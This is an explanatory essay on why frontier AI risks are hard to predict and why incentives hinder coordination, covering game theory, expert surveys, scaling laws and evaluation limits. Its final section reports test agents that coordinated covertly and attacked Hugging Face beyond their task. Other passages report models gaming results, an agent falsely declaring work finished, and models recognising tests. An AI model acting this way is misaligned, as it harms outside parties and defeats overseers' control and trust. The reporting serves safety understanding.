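# Why the risks of advanced AI are hard to foresee, and how incentives stop decision-makers from coordinating on them

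## The argument and the ideas it uses

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. They write software, answer expert questions in science and medicine, and increasingly work as agents, which means that they take actions by themselves, such as running code or using the internet, to finish a task. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Many of the researchers who study how these models could cause serious harm hold two views. They think that nobody can say in advance what new models will be able to do or how societies will react to them, and they think that the people who could take precautions early have weak reasons to do it together. Joined up, the two views make an argument in four steps:

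1. Nobody can list in advance the harms that new models might bring.
2. So a fixed list of rules is not enough, and someone has to act on partial evidence.
3. Those who could act pay for it now, while everyone shares the benefit.
4. So good intentions tend to fail unless institutions change what each party gains and loses.

The claim about listing harms is probably the least disputed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, states that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and that testing before release cannot anticipate every way it might fail. Policymakers must then choose between acting before the evidence is clear and waiting until it may be too late, which the report calls an evidence dilemma. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*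 (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways that plans based on a forecast can fail under this uncertainty: the parties cannot agree on the forecast and do nothing, or they agree on one and it turns out to be wrong.

Unpredictability alone would not be disastrous, though. Nobody can list the side effects of a new drug in advance either, and drug companies compete hard to reach the market first, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that makes nearly the whole four-step argument, attributes this to regulators who refuse approval without extensive testing, courts that impose heavy liability, and doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a safety record. AI developers face much weaker versions of these pressures. If the comparison holds, the argument depends mostly on its last two steps.

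### Two kinds of risk, four kinds of decision-maker

Capability-driven risk comes from what a model can do, whether people misuse it or it acts against their wishes. Help with biological weapons is a common example. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. This kind of danger comes from a single product, and its developer can act to reduce it, for instance by filtering the relevant knowledge out of the training data.

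Societal risk is harm that arises from how many people, firms and states use AI and respond to one another, rather than from one model's failure. Hiring provides a small, well-measured example. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Their letters became better tailored to the job posts, but a tailored letter had been informative to employers largely because it took effort to write. After the tool was introduced, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers turned to applicants' work histories instead, which presumably hurt people who did not have one yet. The tool worked as intended and each applicant had a sensible reason to use it, so no safety test of the model would have caught the problem.

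The harm from cover letters is not catastrophic, but Grey and Segerie put mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the erosion of shared facts in the same category. They note that none of these requires any single AI system to behave badly. They also warn that most real cases will have mixed causes. For example, a model that can find software flaws is a capability-driven risk, and a rush by rival states to deploy it first is a societal one.

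Four kinds of decision-maker could reduce these risks, and each has a reason to hesitate:

- Companies decide what to build and when to release it. One that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor.
- Politicians write the laws, but they work to electoral timetables and their successors can undo what they did. Grey and Segerie give the example of President Biden's 2023 order that made developers of powerful models share safety details with the government, which President Trump rescinded.
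- Citizens vote, buy and work. They would bear much of the harm, yet no single voter or customer changes much by paying attention.
- Governments facing other governments may want safer AI at home and still hold back, particularly if they believe that other countries are not taking comparable measures.

### Externalities, free-riding and promises

Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not make the decision that caused it. Bengio and colleagues point out that when someone uses an AI system to make a fake intimate image of a real person, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product. Externalities can also fall on competitors. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis of insurance for frontier AI, one developer's carelessness could devastate the entire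 industry, much as a nuclear accident damages trust in every reactor. This gives companies a shared interest in policing one another. But because a company that cuts corners pushes most of the losses onto its rivals, companies are likely to take too little care, according to the same analysis.

Free-riding is enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without exercising any oneself. An AI company gains when its competitors improve their security, because attackers then find fewer openings anywhere, but it would rather avoid the expense of improving its own. Countries can reason in the same way about restrictions on dangerous capabilities. Mengesha describes the burden as falling on whoever slows development, narrows the use of a model or pays for emergency capacity that may sit idle, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone. This doesn't require bad faith, since a company can want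 a safer industry and still prefer that someone else go first.

The obvious remedy is for everyone to promise restraint, but those promises are hard to make credible. A credible commitment is a promise others can believe because they would see it being broken and whoever broke it would suffer for it. Grey and Segerie argue that even a company that sincerely intends to keep high safety standards cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement, since its shareholders may press it to cut corners as soon as a competitor pulls ahead. A state could sign an agreement and continue the work in a classified programme. To make breaking a promise expensive, Mengesha suggests that a company name in advance the warning sign that will make it act and post a bond, which it loses if the sign appears and it does nothing.

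### Which game the players are in

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can describe the problem more exactly. Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to slow down for safety or to race. The payoffs below are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
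| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated.

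The lone racer might receive a payoff of 2 instead of 4 if courts held it liable for accidents or large customers refused to buy from it.

| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to slow if B slows, because it gets 3 instead of 2, but it still prefers to race if B races. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both companies slow and one where both race, because in either case neither company gains by changing course alone.

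If A believes that B will slow with probability *p*, slowing gives A an average payoff of 3*p*. In the assurance game, racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so slowing is the better choice when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always 1 more than slowing, so A would race even if it were certain that B will slow.

The remedy therefore depends on which game the players are in. In an assurance game, anything that makes each company more confident that the other will slow down can be enough, such as inspections, shared test results or a reliable channel between them. In a prisoner's dilemma, these measures achieve nothing until someone changes the payoffs. A penalty of 2 on every company that races would be enough, because a lone racer would then get 2 and two racers −1 each, so A would do better by slowing whatever B did.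 Mengesha writes that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination a good deal, which in effect assumes that the players are in something like an assurance game.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield worked through these levers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They named five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a quantity in the example:

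- high trust (a larger *p*)
- shared upside (more than 3 for slowing together)
- low exposure (more than 0 for the company that slows alone)
- low advantage (less than 4 for the lone racer)
- shared downside (less than 1 when both race)

They also thought that companies and states often misjudge their payoffs, for example by caring too much about relative gains or by assuming that their interests conflict more than they do. If that is right, companies and states sometimes mistake assurance games for prisoner's dilemmas.

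The reverse mistake is also possible. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs that gave two unsafe players 2 each per round and two safe players 1 each. Within a single round this is not a dilemma, because both players are better off racing. Game theorists call it Deadlock. It became a dilemma only because unsafe play built up a risk of disaster over the whole race. When that risk was above about 13%, two safe players could expect a higher total than two unsafe ones. Someone who thinks the risk is well below that level will see calls for restraint as a request to give something up for nothing, so much of the disagreement over AI policy may be about how large the risk is.

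Real races have more than two players, many rounds and payoffs that nobody knows, so researchers use formal race models to study them. The same companies can also be in several games at once. For example, *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

### Who holds the view

Some AI companies have made the argument themselves. In *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which announced the Askell paper, OpenAI warned that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to under-invest in safety.

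The largest recent evidence on what specialists think comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew the area estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

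They did this for two scenarios. In business as usual, organisations and governments add no new precautions against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. The average probabilities of catastrophe for four of the risks were:

| Risk | Business as usual | Cost-effective mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
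| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the panel put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% (the top three rows of the table, plus environmental harm and inequality with unemployment), and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. Racing had one of the largest drops, so the panel did not seem to regard it as inevitable. However, Saeri and colleagues caution that risks that start high have more room to fall.

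The panel also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. It rated the public 4 to 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk and 2 to 3 for responsibility on most. Developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies all got 4 to 5 for responsibility, and the developers got 3 to 4 for vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues read this as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the loss while society at large gets the safety. The gap between the two sets of scores is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Air passengers are more exposed to crashes than aircraft makers are, yet flying is safe because standards, enforcement and liability connect the two groups. Support for the four-step argument comes instead from the further claim that such connections barely exist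 yet for AI.

The probabilities deserve caution. The panelists were risk specialists rather than forecasters with a track record, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. Most of them (79%) came from Europe and North America. Each expert also had to imagine what "pragmatic" efforts would include. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though they defined catastrophe far more strictly (800 million deaths in one case). The ranking of risks and the split between exposure and responsibility are probably more reliable than any single percentage. But even the ranking may depend on who is asked. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), several members of a separate European panel were more concerned about near-term and medium-term societal risks than about threats to human survival.

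For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven found a takeover by a misaligned AI system plausible to some degree, and two rejected the idea. Four leaned strongly towards the view that whatever happens will be a complicated chain of events that no simple story captures, which is close to the first step of the argument. On the other half of the argument, David Krueger, a machine learning professor, said "We're really bad at solving global coordination problems" and called that the fundamental issue. The interviews are weak evidence of how common the combined view is, because McLean did not ask everyone about every topic, everyone he interviewed already took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and unusually pessimistic group,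 was available. One reader also objected that the sample leaned towards people close to the leading AI companies and to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field.

Outside that circle there is more doubt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly AI has its effects. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They split over whether governments should set "red lines" (limits that trigger a strong response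 when a developer crosses them), but almost all favoured measures to make companies disclose more.

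## Why a model's abilities are hard to predict before it is trained

Aeroplane engineers choose each part for a purpose, so they can predict much about how an aeroplane will fly before it is built. AI developers have no such design to predict from. They choose a model's general structure, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside it until it fits the training data. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe models as "grown" for this reason, and they expect their behaviour to stay uncertain for as long as developers build them this way.

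Developers can forecast fairly precisely how well a new model will predict text on average, but they have trouble using that average to forecast a particular ability.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by guessing the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. Its loss measures the average error of those guesses. To calculate it, developers take the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, take the natural logarithm, reverse the sign and average the results. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computing. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues then trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula:

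L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.81. In more familiar terms, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from about 14% to 16%. (Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got different constants, but a curve of the same shape.)

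The formula doesn't show which improvements make up those two percentage points. The model might have become slightly better at grammar everywhere, or it might have learned long division, which affects very few tokens. Text relevant to biological weapons is a tiny share of the total, so the average may barely change when the model gets better at predicting it.

According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On a task that asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

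The formula also accounts for less of a model's abilities than it did in 2022. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks or letting it use more computing power to reason before it answers.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On simple arithmetic, one of the paper's examples, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters did much better.

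A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examined whether the jumps came from the models or from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for getting some of the digits right, the arithmetic scores improved smoothly as the models got larger.

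Suppose a task takes ten steps and any mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model's accuracy on each step of a ten-step task improved steadily, someone who tracked only finished tasks would see the model go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. They might also get no early warning. At 60% accuracy per step, the model finishes the task only 0.6% of the time, so a test of 100 attempts would more likely than not record no successes. Real tasks are messier, since agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, and one early error can cause several more.

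*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. So although scoring rules create some of the jumps, they probably don't create all of them.

Jumps in a model's abilities have been hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task in question, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases this let them predict a jump in models that used up to four times as much computing, but the method only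 works for tasks that someone has already thought of.

The dispute matters less for safety than it might seem. A hacker who completes nine of the ten steps of a break-in has not broken in, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matches the harm.

### How forecasters have done

People can also forecast AI progress by judgement, using whatever evidence they like. The largest test of this began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in the relevant field and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened in AI:

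| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This fits Grey and Segerie's view that abilities often arrive faster than experts expect. But four questions are not much evidence, particularly since they all depended on how quickly language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong.

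The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply slow to expect change. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to forecasters' views on long-term risk, so policymakers can't use the results to decide whose warnings to believe.

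*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel, LEAP, that the institute has since set up. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions about AI in science in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list, was proved with AI in November 2026.

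A 60% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened, but when it happened is evidence about how good the forecast was. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, a 60% chance by 2040 implies about a 7% chance by November 2026. Many of them presumably expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved, which would make the chance by November 2026 even lower.

Specialists also misjudged some of the answers AI found that autumn. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Many other results had relied on this assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. In November it settled how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with the size of the grids. OpenAI's answer was an exponent of 9/4, while many researchers had expected 2,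 according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

Experts have also had trouble forecasting abilities a few months ahead. METR, which independently tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

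That forecast badly misjudged the size of the year's growth only if horizons kept rising after May. But the experts clearly had not expected most of that growth to come from one model within three weeks.

### The case that progress is regular

The same record also gives some reason to think that abilities are predictable. If extending the current trend did at least as well as individual forecasters, then trends must contain a lot of information. Single tests are noisy, and each stops being useful once models approach full marks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models from different years. Scores on such indices tend to rise in fairly straight lines for long periods.

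Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), from the technology news site Decrypt. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing and more investment in the organisation.

Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case for this view, because many people saw it as a leap in ability. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, citing its skill at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

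These figures apply to exploiting software flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of free use into the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, the search found one minor flaw and produced four false alarms.

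Seven months is a moderate surprise, because a planner in 2025 who had extended the trend line would have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws by about the end of 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

But how surprising a model looks depends on the trend one compares it with. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, relays an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos breaks the trend for Anthropic's models but not the trend for all companies' models, because Claude models had previously been behind OpenAI's. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the comparison means much. Trends can also speed up or slow down. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a UK government assessment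 that AI's cyber capabilities now double every four months, instead of every eight as before. At the new rate they would grow eightfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the old rate.

### Who can use a predictable average

Even if the index rose in a perfectly straight line, the trend alone would not show when AI will gain a particular ability. A bank that wants to know when AI will be able to break into its systems could use the trend to predict the index's value next year, but it would also need to know the value at which that kind of break-in becomes possible.

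The second can be abrupt. AISI tests models on simulated computer networks, where an agent must carry out a chain of attacks in order. According to an appendix by Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the chain on one of these networks, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. By the ten-step calculation, that is roughly what to expect from a model a few months ahead of trend. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Wiblin says that straight lines on graphs don't rule out huge jumps in practical impact, and that society has to respond to what a model can do, however well it fits the trend.

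A less worrying example comes from the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Probably no one could have predicted this from the overall index.

The average is still useful, much as mortality tables are useful to an insurer, which can set its prices without knowing which customers will die. A government deciding how many experts to hire, or how often to retest models, can use the index to see that serious new abilities are likely within a year or two and pay for general preparations. The index is much less useful to a hospital choosing which of its systems to protect first, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear. Both also need more than a capability score to estimate their risk. Touzet and colleagues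 point out that risk also depends on who would attack, what they would target and how the harm would come about.

### When AI does the research

All of these trends come from a period in which people did most of the research. That could change with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. This is probably the largest unknown in any forecast. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Their example of how it might accelerate is AI speeding up AI research.

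One reading of the evidence is that AI is still some way from automating AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of the published method's gain, or 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for how much its version slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

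Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models that had probably seen the published method in training did not fully match it either, so models seem to be limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as their ability to come up with them.

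Other attempts have gone similarly. The company Prime Intellect had several models compete to improve a training method, and no run produced anything fundamentally new. The trade publication R&D World covered a study in which one agent declared its research project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the work. Rerunning one of the experiments with different supporting software reproduced nearly every failure.

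These tests measure AI working alone, though, and AI that cannot finish a project by itself may still make a researcher much faster. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a training program with the help of an AI model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it does not show how much time either model saved overall.

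The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff had access to the company's internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the period before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known news site, gives the details:

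- The central estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up, though anything from 1.5 to 2.8 lies within the 95% confidence interval.
- It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.
- METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more work researchers would have to get done to double the pace of AI progress. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve because developers use more computing and find better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods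 takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of the work, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. She raises this to perhaps ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and every doubt about the 1.9 also applies to it. If the true acceleration were 1.4 times, the same calculation (with equal contributions) would give about 1.8 times for methods and a little over 3 times for researchers' work, which would still be a large change but much less alarming.

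Few people expected even the smaller number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

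Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI is helping it improve its models. According to Decrypt, the company said in its October report that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, however, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a company can release models more often without improving them by more each year, but they support different forecasts. If the October account is the better guide, it is still reasonable to predict next year's models by extending the old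 trend. If AI is already producing much of the gain, each new model may shorten the wait for the next one, and extending the old trend will underestimate progress.

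## Why tests of a finished model miss things

If nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, the obvious alternative is to train it and test it before release. Testers choose a danger, build a task that would reveal it, get the model's best performance on that task, and infer from the result what the model would do in the real world.

In a hacking test called capture the flag, for example, testers hide a piece of secret data (the flag) on another computer and tell an agent to retrieve it. An agent that succeeds can presumably break into similar computers elsewhere. An agent that fails may lack the skill, but the testers may also have built a broken exercise or given it poor tools.

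### Where each step can fail

Testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three: automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and harmful behaviour by the model itself in high-stakes settings. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, notes that this list is not exhaustive. Testers can also look for the right danger in the wrong circumstances, for instance by examining each agent separately when the harm requires several.

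Tests become less informative as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. The models had already reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge their abilities. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its claim.

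Harder tasks take longer to build and check. Epoch AI and METR made a test in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. According to METR's June 2026 progress report, agents can already recreate some programs that would take people weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

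The third step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

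Most of the rise since March presumably came from better models, but the last 30 points came from changing the setup while keeping the same model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so anyone comparing only standard scores would have ranked it above a model that can get everything right.

To detect a dangerous ability before release, testers would have to match whatever setups outsiders will invent afterwards, and some outsiders may spend months on it. Developers therefore often switch off a model's safeguards during tests so that refusals don't hide what it can do. This makes the results more accurate, but it also makes the test more dangerous to run.

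The last step is to infer from tests before release how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Test results do not reliably predict this, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. A model with excellent exam results may be little help in an office, and one that seems harmless in a short exercise may do damage during a long task with real tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizons, which are easier to interpret than ordinary scores but still describe only how a model does on the tasks METR chose.

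Tests miss some harmful behaviour partly because a model runs far more often in use than in testing. Suppose a model gets through 1,000 test runs without doing anything harmful. Its true rate of harmful behaviour could still be 0.3% per run, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of getting through all 1,000 runs without harm. If people then used it a million times a day in similar circumstances, it would commit about 3,000 harmful acts a day.

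The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that they are also becoming harder to monitor.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a hacking test at OpenAI went wrong. The test measured what two models could do, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

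METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found when they later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some had to exploit a software flaw that could not be exploited, which the test's designers had not realised. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board inside a software service that all of them could reach.

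About 1,200 agents used the board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They gained control of parts of the systems that run the platform.

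METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they had concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have just handed in their flags.

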